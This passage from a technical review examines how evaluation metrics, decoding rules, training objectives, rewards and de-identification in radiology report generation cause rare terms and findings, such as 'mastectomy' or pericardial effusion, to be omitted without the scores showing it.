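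The drops for a single error are more relevant to erasure, since a report that has lost "mastectomy" may have nothing else wrong with it. A single error lowered RadGraph F1 by 0.09 and GREEN by 0.08. Both drops are larger than BERTScore's for multiple errors, but small for a mistake that could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung. Most of the inserted errors were swapped sides or reversed negations, and Sharma and colleagues did not independently check the language model's edits.

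In the same study, clinical experts rated 175 generated reports on which the metrics disagreed most. GREEN's rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.70 and RadGraph F1's was 0.53, while the four text-similarity metrics, including ROUGE and BERTScore, ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. Because these reports were chosen to be difficult, the figures may understate how well the metrics do on ordinary reports.

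In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared errors with harmless edits by using fixed rules to alter reference reports for spine MRI. Their benchmark draws on one dataset of 515 patients with radiologists' reports and another of 218 patients whose reports they built from structured gradings. They scaled the scores so that an identical report gets 100 and a string of randomly drawn words gets 0, which may be one reason BERTScore falls further here than in the CT test.

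| Change to the report | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Structural changes (stock phrases added, whole report repeated) | 11.5% |
| Harmless paraphrase ("small" becomes "minor") | 6.6% |
| Reversed negation | 6.6% |
| Exchanged terminology ("disc bulge" becomes "disc herniation") | 5.5% |
| Wrong spinal level | 5.3% |

Reporting the problem at the wrong disc lowered BERTScore less than replacing a few adjectives with synonyms. The figure for terminology is harder to interpret, because the paper's main text treats these exchanges as diagnostic errors while its supplement describes them as preserving the meaning. Exchanging "stenosis" and "narrowing" plainly preserves it, but a bulging disc and a herniated one are different diagnoses. The ranking also reflects how much text each rule changes, since repeating an entire report is a far bigger edit than altering "L4-L5". This is a problem when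 using BERTScore to detect clinical errors, because the amount of changed text has little to do with clinical importance.

Li and colleagues took 70 chest X-ray reports and had a language model change one aspect at a time, such as the location or severity of a finding. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs of original and altered reports. In half of the pairs the difference was clinically significant (a 3 cm mass becomes 9 cm), and in the other half it was trivial (a tube 1 cm from the windpipe's fork becomes 0.9 cm). A good metric would give the significant pairs low scores and the trivial pairs high scores. The table also shows the average score for 40 significant omissions, in which the altered report leaves out the location, severity or description of a finding, or how it has changed since an earlier scan.

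| Metric (0 to 100) | Significant errors (should be low) | Significant omissions only (should be low) | Trivial differences (should be high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 87.7 | 76.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 89.9 | 66.0 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 76.5 | 74.8 |

Four of these six metrics scored the dangerous reports higher than the harmless ones. Part of this is an artefact, because Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the significant pairs but trimmed it in the trivial ones, so a trivial change altered a larger share of a shorter text. BERTScore still did badly in the first two columns of scores, which don't depend on that comparison. It took off less than three points for a significant omission. CheXbert F1 took off about five points on average, but less than one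 when the missing detail was severity, as expected, since its labels don't record severity.

GREEN gave the largest penalty for omissions, about 24 points, but it took off slightly more, 26 points, for trivial ones. Despite the trimmed context, this suggests that GREEN often detects omissions without distinguishing well between important and trivial ones. In an audit of lost terms, false alarms may be better than missed omissions, since a person can discard false alarms but can't review omissions that were never flagged.

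### Changing the patient's sex in a clinical note

One recent test alters an explicit demographic term. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, studied ambient clinical notes, which software drafts from a recording of a consultation. They planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in 40 human-written notes from a public benchmark. They computed ROUGE-1, BERTScore and a concept score that checks whether two notes mention the same medical terms, doses and lab values.

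In 30 notes they swapped the patient's sex in phrases like "59-year-old male", leaving the rest of the note and the patient's chart unchanged. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.004, BERTScore by 0.001 and the concept score by 0.000. The ROUGE-1 drop is about what the formula predicts, because the notes run to several hundred words and one wrong word in 300 lowers the score by 0.003. As in the 50-word example, deleting the word would lower ROUGE-1 roughly half as much as swapping it.

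Other defects changed few or no words. Moving a sentence from the doctor's assessment into the patient's history did not change ROUGE-1, because it does not account for word order. Deleting every mention of a detail such as a dose or the side of the body lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.007, BERTScore by 0.005 and the concept score by 0.037. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.081 when Gupta and colleagues deleted 15% of the words at random, so it does respond to missing words if there are enough of them.

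The researchers also used language models as judges, each checking for one specific defect. The judge that compared the stated sex with the patient's chart flagged all 30 swaps. Unlike ROUGE and BERTScore, it had a second source to check against. It was checking for contradictions, though, and a note that doesn't mention sex wouldn't contradict the chart.

Clinicians in the same study compared the 40 original notes, which served as references, with the transcripts and concluded that each note omitted at least one fact it should have included. Overall, 17.8% of the facts discussed were inappropriately missing. If a generated note and its reference omit the same fact, comparing them cannot reveal the omission.

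All of this evidence about erasure is indirect. The tests mostly introduce clinical errors, such as a wrong side, a reversed negation or a missing diagnosis. Where Gupta and colleagues do alter a demographic term, they replace it rather than delete it. The results for ROUGE and BERTScore probably carry over to demographic terms, because neither formula treats "mastectomy" or "woman" differently from any other word of similar length and context. This is less certain for the clinical metrics, whose response depends on whether their labels, extractor or language model covers the missing term. The tests also alter every report they score and don't divide the patients into groups, whereas a model that erases "mastectomy" may leave most reports unaffected.

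## How decoding removes rare words

A model can give "mastectomy" a reasonable probability and still never write it, because the model only supplies probabilities and the decoding rule determines which words appear. With the same model and X-rays, one rule may put the word into 3% of reports and another into none.

### From probabilities to text

The probability of a whole report $y$ for an image $I$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$:

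$$p(y\mid I)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid I,\,y_{<t})$$

Suppose that at some point in a report, the usual continuation, such as a sentence about clear lungs, has a probability of 0.97, and a continuation that leads to "mastectomy" has a probability of 0.03. The model writes 1,000 reports that each reach such a point.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. It therefore picks the usual continuation every time, and none of the 1,000 reports mentions a mastectomy. The result would be the same if the usual continuation had a probability of 0.51 and the mention of a mastectomy had 0.49.

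Beam search keeps several partial reports at once. At each step it extends them by every possible token and keeps the few with the highest total probability, and at the end it returns the most probable report. With four partial reports, the mastectomy branch probably survives the first step in second place, but its probability is 0.03 against 0.97, or about 32 times lower. For beam search to return it, the rest of its report would have to be more than 32 times as probable as the rest of the usual one. That's unlikely, because both would mostly continue with the same sentences about the heart and lungs, so the count is again about zero. Very probable text can also lack content. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, cite a finding that a translation model's single most probable output is often no text at all.

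Greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic, so the same image always gets the same report. Stochastic rules draw tokens at random. Plain sampling draws them using the model's own probabilities, which gives about 30 mentions in 1,000 reports, usually between 20 and 40.

Temperature, written $T$, changes the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_T(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v}p(v)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely. At 0.7, the probability of the mastectomy branch drops from 0.03 to 0.0069, or about 7 mentions per 1,000 reports. At 0.3, it drops to about 0.000009, or one mention in over 100,000 reports.

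Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. The mastectomy branch ranks second here, so a $k$ of 50 keeps it and the count stays at about 30. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p$ at 0.9 or 0.95, that set contains only the usual continuation, so "mastectomy" is never sampled.

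### Where the word enters the report

Real reports can differ, because the word may come at a point where the model is less certain. Suppose the four likeliest continuations have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08. These add up to 0.88, so nucleus sampling at 0.9 also includes the fifth, a mastectomy branch with probability 0.03. Rescaling raises that probability to 0.033, slightly more than under plain sampling. Holtzman and colleagues designed the method so that the set of allowed tokens shrinks where one token dominates and grows where many are plausible.

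A report may also have several places where the word "mastectomy" could appear. With five independent places and a probability of 0.03 at each, plain sampling would include the word in 14% of reports. The image also affects the probability. If a missing breast outline raises it to 0.6 for a particular patient, greedy decoding writes the word for her every time.

These cut-offs can exclude words that a person would have chosen. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether five open models could have produced each token of human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles under a given rule. Nucleus sampling excluded 8.0% of the tokens at 0.9 and 3.9% at 0.95, and top-k sampling with a $k$ of 50 excluded 8.1%. A disproportionate share of the excluded tokens were content words rather than function words such as "the". Radiology reports are more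 formulaic than novels, so the rates are probably lower for a model trained on them.

Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested rules that keep every token above a minimum probability. A floor of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% of the tokens humans chose, while nucleus sampling at 0.9 excluded 8.8%. The 0.0003 floor would keep all 30 mentions in the worked example.

### Six decoding settings on chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested how decoding affects actual reports. They took 2,000 frontal chest X-rays from ReXGradient-160K, balanced between women and men. To generate the reports, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that accepts images and text, on 60,000 examples, half from each sex. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then ran this one model with six decoding settings, so the differences below come from decoding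 alone.

Beam search kept four partial reports at each step. Top-k sampling used a $k$ of 50 and nucleus sampling a $p$ of 0.9, both at a temperature of 1. The two temperature settings also used nucleus sampling, with a $p$ of 0.95, which in the worked example would remove even the 7 mentions that a temperature of 0.7 leaves.

| Setting | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | RaTEScore | Unique reports (%) | Type-token ratio (%) | 1 − self-BLEU (%) | Semantic diversity (%) |
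|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | – | – | – | – | 82.45 | 2.915 | 35.70 | 85.23 |
| Greedy | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 1.05 | 12.16 |
| Beam search | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.20 | 5.41 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 36.3 | 0.654 | 10.78 | 55.51 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 97.05 | 2.128 | 33.78 | 83.75 |
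| Top-k | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 100 | 2.540 | 46.73 | 85.80 |
| Nucleus | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 100 | 2.781 | 46.84 | 86.19 |

The last four columns measure diversity. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Self-BLEU measures how much the reports overlap in wording, so 1 − Self-BLEU is higher for more varied text. Semantic diversity measures how much the reports differ in meaning. The type-token ratio for greedy decoding may be a misprint, since it implies reports more than ten times as long as those from beam search, which is unlikely when the ROUGE scores are nearly equal.

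Greedy decoding produced six different reports for 2,000 patients (0.3%), and beam search produced ten. This is template collapse, in which a model gives many patients the same few generic reports. These reports contain 22 to 38 different words, about 5% of the vocabulary in the radiologists' reports.

A developer who picked the setting with the best ROUGE-1 would choose beam search. BERTScore and RaTEScore would give the developer no reason to avoid it, because beam search and greedy decoding score highest on both. Beam search scores well on RaTEScore, even though it compares medical entities, because a normal report matches many patients' entities.

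Sampling lowers the scores mainly by adding text that has no good match in the reference. BERTScore precision drops from 0.81 with beam search to 0.68 with top-k, but recall drops only from 0.76 to 0.74, so the sampled reports cover the references almost as well. Some of the added text may be true and some invented.

Greater diversity can make generated reports less like human ones. About 18% of the radiologists' reports repeated the text of another, which is reasonable when many patients have normal chests. Top-k and nucleus sampling never repeated a report, and their wording varied more than the radiologists' did. A temperature of 0.7 came closest to the radiologists' figures for unique reports and self-BLEU, while top-k came closest for semantic diversity. At a temperature of 0.7, far fewer words lost their link to one sex than under greedy decoding, although many new links appeared. So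 a nucleus cut-off of 0.95 does let rare words through, presumably where the model is less certain.

The collapse was milder in LLaVA-Rad, a model built for radiology reports, which Parikh and colleagues ran on the same dataset. With greedy decoding, 45.7% of its reports were unique, compared with 91.05% at a temperature of 0.7, while the similarity scores differed by at most 2%. So decoding can't explain all of the collapse in the Qwen model, and training probably contributes. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) describes a related pattern in CT reports, where some models' output overlaps more with common normal templates but misses disease.

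### Why overlap scores favour omission

Deterministic decoding would score higher even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. Suppose that in 1,000 cases like the worked example, radiologists write the usual continuation 970 times and "mastectomy" 30 times. Greedy decoding agrees with them in 970 cases. Sampling agrees in about 942, because its random draw matches the radiologist's choice with probability 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.942. Greedy decoding agrees more often even though it never produces "mastectomy", which sampling produces at the correct rate. At the less certain point described above, greedy decoding agrees 40% of the time and sampling about 25%. ROUGE doesn't compare texts position by position, but the same reasoning applies to matching words, so a lower score for sampling doesn't prove that its reports are worse.

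Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, made the broadest comparison of decoding on medical text. They tested 11 strategies on translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue and image captioning, with 100 samples per task and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Beam search had the best average rank. Across 18 combinations of task and model, deterministic strategies had a median ROUGE advantage of 0.0029 over stochastic ones, which was statistically significant but very small. If it is in raw ROUGE-1 points, it equals about one extra matching word in every seven 50-word texts. The study used the best-performing settings for each strategy after tuning, which may have brought the sampling methods closer to greedy decoding than they would be by default.

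They conclude that search-based decoding generally gives higher quality, but they base this on automatic scores, without human ratings or counts of lost terms. BERTScore hardly changed with the choice of decoder, and its standard deviation across strategies averaged about 0.2% of its mean. They warn that deterministic decoding can produce generic text and that automatic metrics can't fully measure factual correctness.

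Min-p sampling sometimes did better than beam search. It had the best average rank for summarisation and the highest ROUGE for the medical image model LLaVA-Med's captions of radiology images. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The lowest fraction Presacan and colleagues tried was 0.05, which puts the cut-off at 0.0485 in the worked example, so min-p also removes "mastectomy". A developer can choose a stochastic decoder by ROUGE and still get one that never writes the word at such a point.

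Decoding also removed gendered words in earlier machine translation systems, without changing the overlap score. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared two German-to-English systems with equal scores on BLEU, a metric that counts matching word sequences. The system that used sampling recovered 35% of the instances of "she" and 33% of "her", while the one that used beam search recovered 4% and 2%. Beam search did better than sampling on male pronouns.

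To equalise the scores, Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam search system after a third of one pass through the data, so undertraining may explain part of the gap. But fully trained systems also shifted towards the more frequent gender under beam search. In translation into German, the more frequent gender was the feminine, because "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you". The bias therefore follows frequency, and beam search under-represents women where the training text mentions them less. With full training, beam search scored 14 BLEU points higher than sampling, so anyone choosing by BLEU would have picked it.

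For chest X-rays there is direct evidence that ROUGE can pick a decoder that is worse on clinical findings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CCS*, ran one report generator at several temperatures on MIMIC-CXR:

| Temperature | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | CheXbert F1, 5 common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.231 | 0.411 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.452 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.487 |

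Greedy decoding had the highest ROUGE-L score but the worst score over all 14 labels. It did about as well as sampling on the five common conditions, so most of its deficit comes from the other nine labels. These are clinical findings and devices, not demographic terms.

A similar conflict appears when a system samples many reports and then selects one. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (*From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, 2026) drew 32 reports per image from each of 13 generator configurations and returned the one that agreed best with the rest. On MIMIC-CXR, measuring agreement by ROUGE-L instead of by CheXbert findings raised the final ROUGE-L by 0.037 on average. But it lowered F1, averaged equally over the 14 labels, by 0.024, with a drop in all 13 configurations. This loss did not occur on IU-Xray, a smaller collection.

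Choosing the sampled report that agrees most with the others could also discard the rare terms that sampling recovers. If each sampled report has a 3% chance of mentioning a mastectomy, 22% of pools of eight will contain at least one mention. Usually only one report in the pool will mention it, and differing from the other seven makes that report less likely to be chosen.

### Why recovered words may be wrong

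The 30 mentions from plain sampling match the number in the radiologists' reports, but they may concern the wrong patients. If the model gives all 1,000 patients the same probability of 0.03, the mentions are placed at random. On average, only one goes to a patient whose reference contains the word, and the other 29 are probably false. If the model instead partly detects the missing breast outline, it might give 0.40 to the 30 right patients and about 0.019 to everyone else. Sampling then still writes the word about 30 times, but about 12 of the mentions are right. Greedy decoding never writes the word in either case.

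Both models would score about the same on counts of unique reports or different words. If all 1,000 patients are women, both would also restore the word's association with women. A false "mastectomy" is arguably worse than a missing one, because it records a surgery, and usually implies a cancer, that the patient never had.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that sampling makes this kind of error more common. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compares greedy decoding with nucleus sampling on a test for hallucinated objects in images. Greedy decoding was more accurate for all four models, and for one model nucleus sampling lowered accuracy by 16.2%. The paper attributes this to low-probability tokens, which often go with ambiguous visual evidence. A faint sign of an old operation is also ambiguous evidence. But sampling may reduce accuracy less in medical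 reports, because a report has many acceptable wordings, while a question about an image usually has one correct answer.

A recovered word can be wrong even when several samples agree on it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the share of sampled reports that assert a finding describes the samples and isn't the probability that the patient has it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two reports generated for the same patient mention surgical clips in the right upper abdomen, a trace of past surgery, but the radiologist's report doesn't. Someone would have to look at the X-ray to find out whether the radiologist left the clips out as irrelevant or the model invented them twice.

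## How training teaches a model to leave words out

A decoding rule can suppress a word only if the model gives it a low probability, and the model learns its probabilities in training. In the worked example, the probability of "mastectomy" was 0.03 for every patient. It could be much higher for a woman whose X-ray clearly lacks a breast outline, but only if the model has learned to connect the missing outline with the word.

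### What next-word training rewards

Most report generators learn by predicting each next token of human-written reports. For a report with $T$ tokens and an image $I$, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid I,\,y_{<t})$$

As in ROUGE-1, every token has the same weight.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 training reports mention a mastectomy, and the model can't tell from the images which ones do. The loss is then lowest if the model gives the word a probability of 0.03 for every patient, so training teaches it only how frequent the word is.

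Recognising every missing breast would reduce the summed loss of an average report by only about 0.135 (with natural logarithms), which is all that the model's uncertainty about the mastectomy adds. Suppose that half of the radiologists write "no effusion" and half write "no pleural effusion". A model that can predict the phrase from a report's opening words reduces the loss by 0.693, about five times as much. The phrase is also easier to learn, because every report provides an example of it, while only 3% provide an example of the operation.

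*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of training leads models to reproduce frequent terms and overlook rare findings such as tumours and fractures. It also shows that few tokens carry the diagnosis. Masking the 10% of tokens with the most influence on CheXbert changed its labels at a rate of 32.7%, compared with 16.4% for tokens masked at random.

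Class imbalance in the datasets makes the problem worse. Normal X-rays dominate, as Parikh and colleagues point out, and most findings are absent from most scans. A model that has learned only the standard normal report already predicts most of the text correctly.

### Template collapse in CT reports

In CT the visual signal is harder to learn from, since a small abnormality may occupy a tiny part of a scan with millions of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and fewer scans with reports are available. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, measured what happens to findings under these conditions. They used CT-RATE, counted here as 25,678 chest CT studies with reports, and compared four public models:

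- CT-CHAT connects an image encoder, which turns a scan into vectors, to a language model fine-tuned on millions of question-answer pairs.
- SAMF combines features from single slices with features from the whole volume.
- Reg2RG ties each finding to a region of the body.
- HULU-Med is a general medical model that accepts many kinds of input.

A classifier checked every generated report for 18 findings, such as a lung nodule or an enlarged heart. Clinical F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each finding, so rare findings count as much as common ones. The researchers also calculated average recall for the rarest quarter of the findings and for the most common quarter.

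To measure variety, they used the effective vocabulary, which takes into account how evenly a model uses its words:

$$\mathrm{effV}_n=2^{H_n},\qquad H_n=-\sum_{g}p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the fraction of $n$-word sequences in the reports that are $g$. Four words used equally often give an effective vocabulary of 4. If one of the same four words makes up 97% of the text and the others 1% each, the effective vocabulary drops to about 1.2.

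The last measure is similarity to normal reports. The researchers averaged the vectors of human reports on scans with none of the 18 findings, then computed the cosine similarity between each generated report's vector and that average.

| Reports | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 | Effective vocabulary, two-word sequences | Similarity to normal | Recall, rarest findings | Recall, most common findings | Share of the most frequent report |
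|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | – | – | 2,402 | – | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.8% |
| CT-CHAT | 0.382 | 0.189 | 392 | 0.877 | 0.035 | 0.207 | 28.9% |
| HULU-Med | 0.340 | 0.194 | 1,393 | 0.845 | 0.058 | 0.300 | 0.7% |
| Reg2RG | 0.245 | 0.185 | 528 | 0.923 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.3% |
| SAMF | 0.388 | 0.097 | 271 | 0.918 | 0.000 | 0.187 | 20.8% |
| CLarGen | 0.298 | 0.486 | 1,826 | 0.730 | 0.628 | 0.622 | 1.8% |

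CLarGen is the researchers' own system, described below. The last column comes from the 1,564 cases that all the systems had in common.

SAMF has the highest ROUGE-L and the lowest clinical F1. Six different reports make up 80% of its output, while it takes 1,204 to make up 80% of the radiologists' reports. CT-CHAT wrote the same report of a normal chest for 452 of the 1,564 patients. The radiologists' most common report also describes a normal chest, but they used it only 13 times.

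More than 95% of the reports from HULU-Med and Reg2RG are unique, yet these models too miss over 90% of the rarest findings. A developer who checked only for duplicates would miss this problem. Reg2RG's reports are closer to the normal average than any other model's, so it seems to describe a normal chest in slightly different words each time.

These findings are not especially rare. Pericardial effusion, or fluid around the heart, was present in 112 of the 1,564 cases, about 7%. CT-CHAT mentioned it in one of those cases, and SAMF and Reg2RG mentioned it in none. "Mastectomy" is much rarer in the example, with 30 mentions in 2,000 reports, or 1.5%.

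Of the 18 labels Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used, "medical material" is the closest to a group-associated term. It covers devices, so it presumably includes implants such as the AICD, a term associated with male patients. The label was present in 157 cases, and recall was 0.191 for Reg2RG, 0.076 for HULU-Med, 0.006 for CT-CHAT and zero for SAMF. The researchers measured the loss of findings, not of demographic terms, and did not separate the results by sex. None of their labels covers a past operation.

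### Where the findings get lost

A model could miss a finding because its encoder doesn't pick it up, or because the finding is in the encoder's vectors but never reaches the text. To tell these apart, the researchers tested three image encoders of increasing quality. With each, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors, fine-tuned a conventional report generator of the CT-CHAT type, and ran CLarGen.

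| F1 with each image encoder | CT-CLIP | Curia | HLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| Conventional generator | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| CLarGen | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.486 |

The classifier's results show that the better encoders capture more of the findings. The conventional generator's reports hardly improve with these encoders, so most of the loss occurs between the image vectors and the text.

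To track individual findings, the researchers also connected the best encoder to two other language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, and fine-tuned them to write reports. Of the findings that CLarGen's detector correctly identified, the Qwen version left out 69.3% and the Llama version 59.6%. Their F1 scores were 0.240 and 0.316, so a conventional generator can score above 0.19, but it still loses much of what the encoder captures.

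The researchers hypothesize that next-word training, combined with class imbalance and a noisy signal, causes the omissions. The experiments fit this hypothesis, but the classifier differs from the generator in more than its training objective. It also learns directly from the labels used in the evaluation and doesn't write text. A stricter test would train the same generator twice, once with the ordinary loss function and once with one that gives rare findings more weight.

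### Detecting first and writing afterwards

CLarGen separates deciding what to report from writing it. First, a detector estimates the probability of each of the 18 findings. It has one learned query per finding, which searches the image vectors for evidence of that finding. It trains on a loss designed for class imbalance, called focal loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FL}=-\sum_{c=1}^{18}\alpha_c\,(1-p_{t,c})^{2}\log p_{t,c}$$

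Here $p_{t,c}$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer for finding $c$, and $\alpha_c$ is larger for rarer findings. The squared factor shrinks a term to about a thousandth of its usual size when this probability is 97%, but only to 94% when it is 3%. The many easy cases in which a finding is absent therefore no longer dominate training.

Next, CLarGen retrieves five human-written reports from the training set. It chooses reports with similar images and matching findings that together cover as many of the predicted findings as possible. Finally, MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, writes the new report from the predicted findings and the five examples. The researchers did not fine-tune this model on CT-RATE, to keep it from learning to write the standard normal report by default.

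CLarGen's F1 is 0.486, compared with 0.194 for the best of the four public models, and it recovers rare findings as often as common ones. It writes at a low temperature of 0.2, so cautious decoding alone doesn't make a system drop rare findings. But its ROUGE-L of 0.298 is lower than that of every public model except Reg2RG. In another of the researchers' comparisons, a fine-tuned version that wrote from the image alone had a ROUGE-L of 0.385 and an F1 of 0.294. With predicted findings and example reports instead, ROUGE-L fell to 0.310 and F1 rose to 0.497.

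The gain in recall comes with many false findings. Scans in the validation set had 3.43 findings on average, while CLarGen's reports contained 5.25. Its miss rate implies that about 2.25 of these were correct and 3 were false. The Qwen version's reports contained only 1.51, of which about 0.7 were false. An F1 averaged equally over findings does little to penalize this, as Lipton and colleagues' "Platypus" example showed. Three false findings may be worse for a patient than a report from a cautious model with a low F1.

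CLarGen might also lose demographic terms. Its detector has no label for mastectomy, so the word could enter a report only through the language model or an example report, which describes another patient. The method's description lists age and sex as possible inputs, but the published prompt has no place for them.

### Rewards built on overlap scores

After next-word training, some developers continue with reinforcement learning. In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes several reports for the same image and a reward function scores each one. A report's advantage is

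$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Training then makes reports with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

In theory, using an overlap score as the reward could erase rare words more thoroughly than next-word training does. Next-word training leaves "mastectomy" at a probability of 3%, so plain sampling can still produce it. But a word needs a probability of about 17% to raise a ROUGE-1 score of 0.35. Reports that mention a mastectomy would therefore tend to score below their group's average, and training would push the word's probability towards zero, until sampling could no longer produce it. Many methods limit this effect by penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. For demographic terms this is all conjecture, because studies of such rewards measure findings and text similarity.

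Overlap scores are common in current rewards. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) combines BLEU-4, METEOR (another overlap score) and ROUGE-L with a clinical score. *DobicVLM* (2026) bases 35% of its reward on ROUGE-L for the impression, 30% on correct section headings, 30% on mentioning anatomical terms from a set list, and 5% on suitable length. A stock normal report with the right headings, every listed term and a suitable length would therefore get at least 0.65 out of 1, whatever the X-ray showed.

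The evidence on findings is more reassuring. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) used BLEU-4 as the only reward and still reached a CheXpert F1 of 0.506 on MIMIC-CXR, 4.5% above earlier leading methods. CheXpert is the set of 14 labels that CheXbert assigns. But an earlier training stage gave the model hints from a disease classifier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

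Lu and colleagues varied the reward. With diagnostic F1 alone, their model reached an F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Adding BLEU-2 from the start gave 0.510 and 0.081, and adding it only in a second phase gave 0.516 and 0.097. The drop of 0.004 in F1 is weak evidence for the conflict between accuracy and style that they infer from it. Evidently, the reward can include an overlap score without much loss of accuracy on the 14 labels. Mastectomy isn't one of those labels, so no part of this reward specifically rewards the model for keeping the word.

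### Training text without the patient's details

Before hospitals share reports, they usually remove details that could identify a patient. This de-identification can remove explicit demographic terms from the training data. If the training reports contain "a ____-year-old woman", the model can't learn from that phrase how radiologists write about age.

De-identification does not have to remove every age. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes with substitute names and dates, keeps ages up to 89 and, following a US privacy rule, changes higher ages to 89, so a reader can still tell that those patients are older adults. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) recommends reducing ages to the coarsest level that still has clinical meaning.

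De-identification tools also remove text that identifies nobody. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes this in a widely used collection of hospital discharge summaries, where even words in section headings are sometimes missing. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) measured it for several tools. On 204 referral letters to rheumatologists, a tool based on ClinicalBERT correctly removed 6,806 identifying tokens and wrongly removed 27,397 others. Some of those errors may be harmless, because the researchers did not count the names of doctors and clinics as identifying. On 2,000 discharge summaries, 89% of the same tool's removals were correct.

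Aghakasiri and colleagues also criticise an existing test for lost clinical information, which compares the diagnosis codes a model predicts before and after de-identification. A change to a patient's history or family status can affect treatment but usually leaves the codes unchanged, so the test misses it.

This may make report generators omit demographic terms, but that is conjecture. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* that researchers have made little effort to understand how training on redacted text affects clinical models. An ordinary audit could easily miss such an effect, because the reference reports usually come from the same redacted collection. If the age is missing from both the generated report and the reference, comparing them shows no loss.

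De-identifying images may also remove the visual evidence for words that remain in the reports. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *A Utility-preserving De-identification Pipeline for Cross-hospital Radiology Data Sharing*, replace real chest X-rays with synthetic ones. They ban a list of words, including demographic attributes, from the image prompts but pair each synthetic image with the original report, so the report's words survive. A classifier that identified 50 patients from real X-rays with 97.21% accuracy was only 4.57% accurate on the synthetic ones. The researchers did not test whether signs of a patient's sex or past surgery remain in the synthetic images. If a synthetic image shows two ordinary breast outlines and its report mentions a mastectomy, a model trained on the pair learns that the image doesn't help to predict the word.

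### Training on generated reports

Once generated reports enter hospital records, later models may learn from them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme version of this. They fine-tuned a language model on human-written clinical text and had it generate new text, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on that output alone and repeated the cycle. Over four generations, the vocabulary of the radiology reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. One likely reason is that once one model stops using a word, the next has no example to learn it from.

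In a similar experiment with 1,000 eye-clinic notes, the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, even though the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456. Most of the new words were irrelevant to the patient's care.

The study also measured a heavy skew towards middle-aged men in the generated data. This skew concerns which patients the data represent, and it doesn't establish that reports about women lose particular terms. The experiment assumes that no human-written text enters later training. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety.

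### Steering away from unwanted phrases

Developers sometimes suppress phrases on purpose, such as "no interval change" in the report of a patient who has no earlier scan. One way to do this is to delete comparisons with earlier scans from the training reports and retrain the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that the model then also loses the ability to describe real changes.

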